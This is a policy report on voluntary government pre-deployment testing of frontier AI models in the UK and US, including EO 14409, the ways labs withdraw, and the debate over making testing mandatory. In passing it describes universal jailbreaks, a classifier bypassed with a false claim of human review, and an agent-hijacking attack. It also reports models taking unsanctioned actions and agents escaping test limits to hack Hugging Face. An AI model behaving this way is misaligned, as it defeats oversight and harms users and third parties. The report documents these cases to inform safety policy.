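# Voluntary pre-deployment testing agreements and what happens when labs withdraw

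## What a voluntary testing agreement is and how these arrangements grew

Under a voluntary testing agreement, an AI developer gives a government body early access to a model, though no statute requires it to. These agreements cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. The purpose is pre-deployment testing, in which government specialists probe a model's dangerous abilities, and the protections around them, before the developer releases it to customers or the public.

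Two government bodies carry out most of the work described here. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The other parties to the agreements are the leading AI developers, or labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

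The published agreements may contain less than the word "agreement" suggests. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) is "voluntary, not legally binding". Testers also cannot veto a release. In an early account of its methods, the AI Safety Institute (AISI, 2024) called itself a "secondary check" rather than a regulator, and wrote that it was "ultimately not responsible for release decisions" by the companies whose systems it evaluates. A developer could launch a model the day after receiving a worrying report from AISI without breaching any published term.

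### One test from start to finish

A test starts when the developer chooses to tell the government that a model is coming. No published term in either country sets how long before launch the developer must do this. AISI then decides whether to assign staff to the model. In 2024 it lacked the capacity to test every release, so it chose models by estimated risk, using rough indicators such as the computing power used in training and how widely the developer planned to offer access.

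The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written after its first year of work, gives the fullest public description of what happens next. Staff write the experimental plan and a draft of the report before the model arrives. Research directors and outside advisers review the material in advance so that testing can begin as soon as access opens. The institute uses one code name for the company and another for the exercise, and restricts the details to people who need them.

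The developer then decides how much access the testers get. The most limited form is the ordinary interface, where testers type requests and read answers much as customers would. The model's safeguards, which are the training, filters and account controls meant to stop it from helping with harmful requests, stay on. A refusal therefore shows that a safeguard worked once, but gives little evidence of what the model could do for somebody who got past it. For this reason, AISI has asked for a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests. It has also asked to be able to switch other safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model, which means giving it extra training.

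A further level of access is to the weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and retrain the model on their own machines, out of the developer's sight. AISI did not include weights in its list of what a good test needs, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentioned them when describing in September 2025 what they had provided. The list in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) included prototype safeguards, helpful-only variants, internal policy guidance on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) described versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. Testers also saw live scores from Anthropic's classifiers, the filter models that flag harmful exchanges.

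American practice looks similar. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that the agreements support testing in classified environments. Such testing might require a copy of the model on government computers, though NIST did not explain how it works.

The tester chooses what to test, and AISI keeps its detailed methods confidential to prevent gaming. To test hacking ability, it relies heavily on "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model uses software tools to find a piece of data hidden in a target computer system and a program scores the result. For chemistry and biology, AISI asks the model expert-written questions that request instructions or help when a procedure goes wrong, and a second model grades the answers against an expert's marking scheme. Slower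 studies compare volunteers who have the AI with volunteers who have only existing tools such as internet search. To assess autonomous behaviour, AISI tests whether a model can carry out long chains of actions with little human control. In 2024 its concerns about autonomy included models that copy themselves online or build models more capable than themselves. Specialists separately attack the safeguards to see whether they hold.

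A low score on any of these tests may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Testers try to rule out the second explanation through elicitation, which involves better prompts, fine-tuning, added tools, more computation and repeated attempts. AISI conceded that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get the most out of a model that a determined user could.

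The institute arranged its tests in tiers, with a worrying result in one triggering the next:

| Tier | What testers do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting |
| Standard | Elicitation tailored to the model, new attack strategies, some expert probing | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert attack exercises, possibly studies with human volunteers | Several weeks |

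These date from AISI's first year, and AISI described them as an ideal it was still working towards. They still give a sense of scale, since a lab that offers access ten days before launch has in effect chosen the light tier.

After testing, AISI reports its findings to the developer. AISI decides what the report contains, does not guarantee its accuracy, and does not aim to certify a system as "safe". The developer decides how to respond. OpenAI has described how this worked in 2025. From May, AISI attacked the company's safeguards against biological misuse, including those for the GPT-5 model and for ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. The two teams met roughly once a week. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded to some by fixing its products, to others by changing how it enforced its rules on accounts, and to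 others by retraining its filters. AISI then tested again. The work continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and OpenAI stressed that the collaboration was not tied to any single launch.

The release decision belongs to the developer alone. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, describes one such decision. The company concluded that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework, the internal policy it uses to grade dangerous capabilities. It delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections, then judged those protections sufficient. OpenAI had written the threshold and gathered the evidence itself, and it cited no government approval when it cleared the model.

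### From pledges to agreements, 2023 to 2026

The arrangements began with voluntary safety commitments that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies in 2023. Sixteen companies had signed by the following summer, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. In November 2023 the British government hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park and launched its institute there. The companies present agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models, according to a minister's statement to the UK Parliament, but nobody defined "appropriate". Some also committed to work with the new institute on testing before deployment.

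A second summit, in Seoul, produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, published on 21 May 2024. When the British government was asked a year later about Google's compliance, the minister Feryal Clark replied that it expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements", but she named no consequence for companies that did not (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025).

The first formal American agreements followed on 29 August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US institute. The memoranda set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. They went further than the earlier pledges because they gave a named office a way to examine particular models. The institute also planned to work with its British partner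 to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

In 2025 both governments changed their emphasis. Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name on 14 February, the same day it published a memorandum with Anthropic. The United States renamed its own institute in June. It also reopened the 2024 agreements, although it is unclear when it finished renegotiating them. NIST disclosed the renegotiation only in May 2026, saying that the terms now reflected instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identified the renegotiated agreements as those with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's wording reflects the new priorities. In 2024 it described joint research on safety risks and ways to reduce them, but by 2026 its stated purposes included giving the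 government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition".

Agreements announced on 5 May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI brought the number of developers with American agreements to at least five. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that the developers had still not released. In October 2025 the minister Kanishka Narayan gave Britain's count as over 30 models since November 2023, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Because the American figure counts evaluations and the British one counts models, they are a poor guide to which body has done more.

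### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, four weeks after the May agreements, President Trump signed an executive order that created a second American testing channel, focused on hacking. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is usually cited as EO 14409, and Section 3 is the part relevant to testing.

That section first directs officials to build a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government communications, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who heads a White House office known as ONCD. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity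 Order* (2026), noted that the order chose an intelligence agency over a civilian body such as NIST. In May NIST had presented CAISI as industry's main point of contact for testing, but under the June order NIST's director is only consulted on the design of the process.

Developers cannot check their models against the threshold because it is secret. A lab with a strong model therefore has to ask the government whether the model is covered, as another firm, Latham & Watkins, advised in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*.

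The order also calls for a voluntary framework that lets developers do three things. They can ask for a ruling on whether a model is covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for "up to 30 days" before they plan to give it to "other trusted partners". They can also work with officials to choose those partners, who receive the model before its general release, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

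The framework gives the government access to a model up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners, though people often describe it as a 30-day review before public release. Because 30 days is a maximum, a lab that offers access three days ahead is still within the text. If a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and utilities on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public. If the developer releases it to the partners and the public on the same day, the government has it at most 30 days before the public. The order does not define "trusted partners", a gap that Latham & Watkins also noted, and it sets no minimum interval between the partners' access and general release.

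Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The White House repeated the point in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The clause stops officials from treating this section as a legal basis for a permit system, but it does not ban licensing, and a later section of the order preserves any authority agencies already hold under other laws. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a lab that believed officials had mishandled its model would need some other legal ground for a claim, such as a separate contract.

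According to The Next Web, an earlier draft of the order went further than the signed text, with a mandatory 90-day review before release and formal government authority to evaluate frontier models. Trump called off a signing of that draft planned for 21 May over fears that it would make the country lose its lead in AI. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the postponed draft as "nearly identical" to the signed text, which is hard to reconcile with a change from mandatory to voluntary review. The draft reportedly included a 90-day window, but the claim that the review was mandatory is doubtful.

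The order gave officials 60 days to design the framework, which Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) calculated as a 1 August deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final and that companies would come in the next day to discuss it. The administration had still not published the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

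By November CAISI had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, as PBS News reported in *AP sources* (2026). Officially, it remains a division of the Commerce Department.

### What the public can know of the terms

The British government has published short memoranda with several labs. The American memoranda do not appear to be public, and outsiders know about them from NIST's announcements.

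The Google DeepMind memorandum has the most specific duration, running for 36 months from the last signature, to about the end of 2028. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) has no end date. NIST has given no end date for any of its five agreements and has said only that the drafters left them flexible enough to keep up with the technology.

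Neither the Google DeepMind nor the Anthropic memorandum has a clause on how a party leaves or how much notice it must give. Such a clause may have been unnecessary, since the memoranda are not binding and a party can simply stop cooperating. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* uses the same non-binding wording. It is unknown whether the American agreements require notice or provide any remedy when a lab stops cooperating.

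The British texts contain surprisingly few commitments about access. Google DeepMind agreed to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models", but the text doesn't specify whether that access comes before release. The Anthropic memorandum refers to continuing a research collaboration and does not mention unreleased models. Early access in Britain depends mainly on practice rather than written commitments. By July 2026 that practice was established enough for Narayan to tell Parliament that AISI was already receiving recent core frontier models before deployment, including Google DeepMind's, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. The 2024 American agreements are clearer, at least in NIST's summary, which refers to access "prior to and following" public release.

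There may also be unpublished documents. The British memoranda are "without prejudice" to binding agreements, which leaves room for separate contracts on secrecy or intellectual property. AISI has described its internal rules for handling commercially sensitive material, and EO 14409 requires protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, along with limits on use and disclosure, but neither shows what a particular lab has negotiated. NIST has disclosed that evaluators "from across government" may take part in CAISI's tests, so agencies other than the one named in the agreement may also examine a model. It is also unclear whether a lab can limit which agencies take part.

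AISI aims to publish part of its results and withholds proprietary, sensitive or security-related material. After a joint British and American test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, NIST published only the American biology findings because AISI chose not to release its own. No public term specifies whether a developer can review a report before publication or block it. Whether a test has taken place can also be confidential. In January 2026, a parliamentary question asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. Narayan answered that the government "does not give a running commentary" on models under test, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

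### Four forms of withdrawal

Because so little is written down, "withdrawal" here covers any step by which a lab stops giving access that it had agreed to give or customarily gave, whatever its motive. This includes holding a model back at another government's request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) covers one such request, in which American officials reportedly asked developers to withhold models from AISI in 2026 before reversing course.

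The plainest way for a lab to withdraw is to end the agreement, either by telling the government that it will no longer take part or by letting a fixed term, such as Google DeepMind's 36 months, run out without renewal. The agreement then covers none of the lab's future models. An announcement would be easy to report and would lead people to ask what the lab had to hide, which may be one reason to withdraw less openly.

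A lab can instead keep the agreement but skip a model, and may still submit later models for testing. Anthropic skipped one in September 2026, when it launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* and ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Outsiders may be unable to tell a skipped model from one the testers never asked for, because AISI has never promised to examine every release and the government does not usually confirm which models it has received. The absence of a published test therefore does not prove that a lab withheld the model.

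Delaying access leaves the agreement and the model in place but shortens the time for testing. Under AISI's tiers, if access slips from five weeks before launch to one, there is no longer time for the expert attack exercises and human studies, and automated tests remain. If access slips past the launch date, the testers can still find flaws, but the developer can no longer fix them before the public has the model. Delay then has much the same effect as skipping pre-deployment testing, and a lab can describe either as access that is still to come.

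Narrowing means that a lab gives testers less access or information than before. The lab might deliver a model on time but offer only the ordinary interface instead of a helpful-only version, withdraw fine-tuning access, or stop sharing classifier scores and details of how its safeguards work. Both sides could still truthfully report that a test took place, but the results would be less informative, because poor performance on a dangerous task might reflect the safeguards or weak elicitation rather than the model's limits. Of the four, narrowing is the hardest for outsiders to detect, since usually only the lab and the testers know what the lab supplied last time, and both may have promised to keep it confidential.

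## The case for keeping testing voluntary

A lab can withdraw in any of these four ways without breaking a law. The Trump administration and some policy writers still want testing to stay voluntary, and the labs mostly agree, with qualifications. Supporters of voluntary testing expect the government to get more from cooperation than from compulsion, and they fear that a testing requirement would grow into a licensing system.

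The administration's argument is mainly about the proper role of government. In its fact sheet on EO 14409, the White House contrasted Trump's approach with the "top-down" regulation of the Biden years and wrote that government "should partner with innovators – not stifle them". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had made a similar argument a year earlier, when he presented CAISI's new name as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In September 2026, after alarming reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration has not said how it will monitor them, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

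Chris Fall, who took charge of CAISI in April 2026 and resigned in July (Quartz, 2026), made a narrower claim. In NIST's announcement of the May agreements, he called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI and credited the collaborations with helping CAISI expand its work. He defended testing but did not argue that a law would make it worse.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the June order "an important step" in remarks that VKTR published. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the government negotiations before the wide release of GPT-5.6 as "a very productive process", according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). But OpenAI does not want to rely on cooperation alone. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) set out the company's view that the federal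 government should lead testing through a stronger CAISI, and wrote that developers of the most capable systems should meet "clear requirements", including independent audits and incident reporting.

A month before Trump signed the order, Ball and Frazier (2026) proposed in *Kicking the Tires* that labs give CAISI two or three weeks with any model that has materially new capabilities. If CAISI concluded that the model would expose hospitals, utilities or election offices to attack, it would alert the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American networks. If CISA's director then decided that a significant incident was imminent, the agency could draw on an existing emergency fund to help threatened organisations find and fix their weaknesses. The test would warn defenders, and nobody would approve or forbid the release.

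### What willing labs share

Testers find flaws faster when the developer helps them. During UK AISI's work on biological safeguards in 2025, OpenAI switched off selected protections so that testers could probe one component at a time. It also disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts and built custom configurations in response to AISI's findings. Anthropic gave government testers the design of its safeguards, a record of known weaknesses, and the specific requests its policies prohibit. The two sides were in daily contact during critical phases. AISI wrote in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that its evaluations had benefited from this "in-depth model access".

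Ball and Frazier doubt that the president could order anything similar under existing law. The likeliest basis is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government direct industry to meet national defence needs. President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump later rescinded, relied on the act to require testing of AI models. The act also lets the government gather information, but Ball and Frazier read that power as one to take testimony and inspect a firm's books, records and properties, usually to find weak points in supply chains. They concluded that compelled disclosure of a model does not fit neatly into any part of the act.

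This argument is about the law as it stands. Congress could require developers to hand over unprotected models and safeguard documents. It would be harder to require engineers to share hunches about where a filter is weak, or to rebuild a test system because outside testers had a new idea. A company compelled to cooperate may also have its lawyers work out the legal minimum and supply only that. This prediction is plausible, but it can't yet be checked because neither Britain nor the United States has had a testing law.

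In return, labs gain access to government knowledge about weapons and foreign hackers that a company cannot lawfully acquire by itself. Anthropic named cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling as areas where officials could offer expertise. Its clearest example, which was separate from release testing, is a classifier that looks for attempts to misuse its models for nuclear purposes. Anthropic developed it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that the company used the classifier on real Claude traffic and that early data suggested it performed well. The company also planned to share the approach with other developers through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

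Access to officials' secret knowledge gives labs a self-interested reason to keep participating in testing, which is more reliable than goodwill. It is a weaker argument for keeping testing voluntary, because officials would have the same knowledge under a mandatory system and could share it just as freely.

### Rules that go out of date

The parties to a voluntary arrangement can change what they test as soon as both agree, without having to amend a regulation first. CAISI and OpenAI did so in July 2025, well before the more flexible agreements of May 2026. Their joint work had previously focused mainly on what models could do in fields such as hacking and biology. That month, they tried attacking the security of a whole product that acts on a user's behalf.

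Opponents of licensing often compare it to drug approval. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was considering whether advanced models should be released only once they were "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve medicines before companies can sell them. In reply, *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay by writers who had opposed AI licensing since 2023, noted that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to go from discovery to registration, while many AI models are released and replaced within 10 to 15 months.

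Lyons (2026) argues in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that an official certificate for a language model would create "a false sense of security". Lyons contrasts language models with drugs, whose risks are bounded and measurable because their chemistry is fixed. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of parameters and an almost unlimited range of inputs, and even its developers cannot predict all its failures.

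Lyons is persuasive about certificates, but AISI does not issue them, and the public could misread a voluntary test in the same way. The objection about speed applies mostly to laws that specify the tests themselves, since a legislature can require testing and leave the methods to the testers. Flexibility also makes planning harder for the labs, which schedule launches months ahead, because officials can change the arrangement at will. In July 2026 Lehane observed that the government was already testing models before it had finished its framework, and he asked for "a consistent and repeatable approach".

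### What licensing might cost

The essay against an "FDA for AI" also argues that slow approval causes deaths. The FDA approved the beta blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites expert estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. It attributes such delays to the public blaming regulators when a drug does harm but rarely for deaths that an unapproved drug would have prevented. An AI regulator would face the same incentive, and delaying a model might hold up medical diagnosis, drug discovery and the defence of hospital networks at the same time.

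Licensing might also protect the companies that already lead. Lyons argued that OpenAI and Anthropic could absorb the cost of compliance far more easily than a startup could, and noted that Altman had asked the Senate for a federal licensing scheme in 2023. Vice President JD Vance made a similar argument in Paris in February 2025, when he warned that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents". The Cato Institute (2026) warned that officials could also use an approval process to punish companies out of favour. According to VKTR, fear of slowing American developers relative to Chinese ones helped push the administration towards a voluntary framework.

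These objections are strong against a system that requires permission to release any model, but weaker against a duty to submit a model for testing while the developer keeps the release decision. Ball and Frazier's own window lasts two or three weeks, and OpenAI voluntarily held Astra back for several weeks, so a short test would cause far less delay than the decade that propranolol waited. The effect on competition would depend on which models the law covered. A rule confined to frontier models would not affect most startups, though it could hurt a small or open-source developer that reached the frontier without a compliance department.

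Lyons also had a recent example of a lab acting responsibly without a law. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its Mythos model publicly for now, because internal tests had shown that it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities across the digital economy. The company gave a small group of firms, including Amazon and Google, access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could improve their defences. AISI tested the model and found that it could manage a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, work that would take people about 20 hours, as Ball and Frazier recounted. Some people dismissed Anthropic's decision as publicity, but the voluntary test gave outsiders a reason to believe the company's alarming claim.

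### Flaws found and fixed

Defenders of voluntary testing can most easily point to CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. NIST gave that total after a sentence that covered testing before release, assessment after release and "other research", so some of the evaluations may not have been pre-deployment tests. The count also measures only activity, and NIST's announcement did not include the number of flaws that CAISI had found or that developers had repaired. The best evidence on those results comes from a handful of cases.

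The fastest documented repair was to ChatGPT Agent, where OpenAI fixed a security problem within one business day of hearing about it. CAISI had early access to the product, which helped its staff understand how the system was built, and they attacked it after its release in July 2025. They found two vulnerabilities that at first looked useless to an attacker because of other protections, then combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI agent itself. The full attack worked about half the time and would have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. Because the product was already public, the case shows the value of a working relationship more than the value of testing before launch.

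AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards, which began before the launches of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, was slower and broader. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many different harmful requests. They found several that worked against OpenAI's monitoring systems, along with configuration errors that let harmful material pass in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI retrained its monitors and corrected the configurations, but it did not publish how long each repair took. AISI judged that the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end. A successful attack now required sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack succeeded.

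Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that guard its models against jailbreaks, including the versions for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Testers found they could get material past an early version by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed it, and Anthropic patched the weakness. Another attack disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic redesigned its safeguard architecture instead of blocking only that method. Anthropic didn't say how long the repairs took here either. It reported that testers found flaws both before and after deployment, but it didn't date each one.

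The 2026 cases give weaker support to voluntary testing. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.5, which describes the model's risks and safeguards, on 23 April. AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI responded by updating the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

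In July, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its pre-launch testing of GPT-5.6. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and countered them before release, but AISI expected further work to turn up similar ones, according to a summary of the company's system card by Penligent, a security vendor. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the company's safeguard testing as more intensive than for any earlier release and commits it to running automated attacks on its own safeguards throughout deployment. Voluntary access gave OpenAI time to fix the vulnerabilities AISI had found, but it could not show that no others remained.

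### Whether cooperation survives a conflict of interest

Most of what the public knows about these repairs comes from the companies that made them. OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts on the same day in September 2025, and AISI and NIST referred readers to those posts for details. A lab that had ignored a serious warning would have no reason to write a similar post, and CAISI has since stopped publishing its research. Labs do publish some bad news. For example, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol had twice taken unsanctioned actions outside a simulated hacking exercise during AISI's tests. But the known cases are still a selection, so nobody can tell from them how often developers act on testers' findings.

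The cases are also easy ones, because a company wants to fix a hole that lets strangers take over its customers' accounts even if the government has no interest in it. Neither of the September 2025 accounts describes a developer postponing a launch because of an institute's findings. Such a delay would be a better test of voluntary cooperation, since the company would lose revenue and perhaps its lead over a rival.

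Cooperation has already proved less steady than the posts suggested. In September 2025 Anthropic encouraged more companies to work with the two institutes. Semafor reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) that Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 a year later without AISI's tests, raising fears in Britain that the US government would become the only reviewer of frontier AI. In *Beware of Today's Executive Order on AI Vanishing Without Legislation*, Steidler, who supports the voluntary framework, welcomed the companies' public pledges but predicted that others would eventually skirt the framework unless Congress wrote it into law.

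Defenders reply that a lab has more to lose by refusing than critics assume. Ball and Frazier imagined the headline "AI Lab Bypasses Federal Testing; Cyberattacks Proliferate", and politicians blaming a contested election result on a model released days before the vote. Lyons expects lawsuits to add to the pressure, because courts can make a developer pay for harm it should have prevented. But lawsuits come after the damage, and the threat to a lab's reputation works only if the public learns that the lab refused. Governments usually don't disclose which models they have received.

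Another answer is to reward participation more. Ball (2025) proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers that opt in. In exchange, these developers would be protected from liability when customers misuse their models. This would give labs a strong reason to stay, but it would weaken the lawsuits that Lyons relies on, so the two proposals are hard to combine.

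A better-funded tester would also have more to offer. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues for avoiding overregulation in the short term while building up the government's capacity. CAISI is far from having that capacity. Estimates of its annual budget range from $10 million (ABC News) to $20 million (Steidler). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee in July 2026 that he agreed the budget should rise to $100 million.

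Finally, Ball and Frazier argue that labs should cooperate because it is their best protection against compulsory testing. This may well be the strongest incentive, but it works only while labs believe that testing could become mandatory. The administration weakened that belief by stating in EO 14409 that nothing in the testing section authorises a licence requirement. By late June, however, Ball was worried that the order had gone too far. He argued in *What Should Be Done* that it had in practice created an involuntary approval regime rather than the voluntary testing he had defended.

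## The case for a legal duty to test

Ball feared that the June order had become too coercive, whereas supporters of a testing law object that labs can still refuse. On the day Trump signed the order, the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that educates the public about advanced AI, called on Congress to make the government review compulsory. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said the companies "cannot be trusted to do the right thing voluntarily", as Burg and Worcester reported in *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders also objected that the order was only voluntary. British MPs made a similar argument in November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warns that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release".

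### When a lab is most tempted to refuse

Suppose a lab has finished a model and plans to launch it in four weeks. If its engineers have found little wrong with the model, giving AISI access takes some of their time and may earn the company some credit. If they suspect that the safeguards will fail, the same access could lead to weeks of repairs and leave a government record that the company knew of the problem before launch. If a rival is about to release a comparable model, the lab may also lose customers with each week of testing, whether or not its own model has problems.

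A lab has the strongest reasons to skip or shorten a test when its model is probably flawed or its race with other labs is close, which is also when a hurried launch is most dangerous. If labs act on these reasons, the models that reach testers will be safer than average, and good results for those models will be weak evidence that the untested ones are safe.

Customers could treat a missing test as a warning, which could weaken labs' temptation to skip testing, but only if governments disclosed which models they had received.

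The evidence that labs behave this way is mixed. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the Commons' Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported in 2024 that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release, and asked the next government to identify any developers that had refused. The events of September 2026 are harder to interpret. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to submit a model twice within a month, but American officials had reportedly asked developers to hold models back.

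Labs have also handed over models that they expected to cause alarm, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April. A company can get publicity from a finding that its model is very good at hacking. It gains much less from a finding that its safeguards fail, yet OpenAI gave AISI access to GPT-5.6 after the institute had defeated the safeguards on GPT-5.5. Supporters of a law don't need to show that most labs refuse, because a scheme that examined nineteen out of twenty dangerous models would still have failed if the twentieth caused a disaster.

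### What careful firms pay

Voluntary testing also puts the firms that take it seriously at a disadvantage. A lab that gives testers three weeks and then spends two more on repairs may launch five weeks later than it could have. A rival that offers no access loses no time, and customers rarely learn which lab allowed testing. In September 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee planned to ask Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic what prevents competition from producing a "race to the bottom in safety", according to its *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). A law would impose the same delay on each competitor it covered, so a lab could cooperate without worrying that one of them was using the time to get ahead.

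This may be one reason some labs ask for rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged Congress to make developers of powerful models disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risk before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

However, companies prefer rules they find tolerable. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than a bill already before Congress and argued that it might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic had promised to revise the draft.

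In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders' office lists pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their models outpaced their safeguards, and argues that none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to back them up.

### Who should judge the risk

When a developer and its testers disagree about whether a model is safe enough, a voluntary agreement leaves the decision to the developer. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee objects to this, arguing that a government accountable to Parliament must ultimately decide which risks society should accept.

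Some of these disagreements are not technical. Two teams could run the same test, agree on the score and still disagree about whether to launch. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that safety work involves deciding what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. No one requires labs to disclose that these are choices.

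A law could also apply to models before their release. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, cited the incident when she asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The agents did this during testing, so a government check shortly before a public launch could have come too late to prevent it.

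Americans for Responsible Innovation, another campaign group, wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). That would let officials see work inside the labs, though a duty to disclose is much weaker than a duty to submit to tests.

### What existing laws require

California and New York have passed laws that mainly require disclosure. The European Union requires developers to test their own models and lets officials run further tests. None of these laws makes a developer give government testers access before every release.

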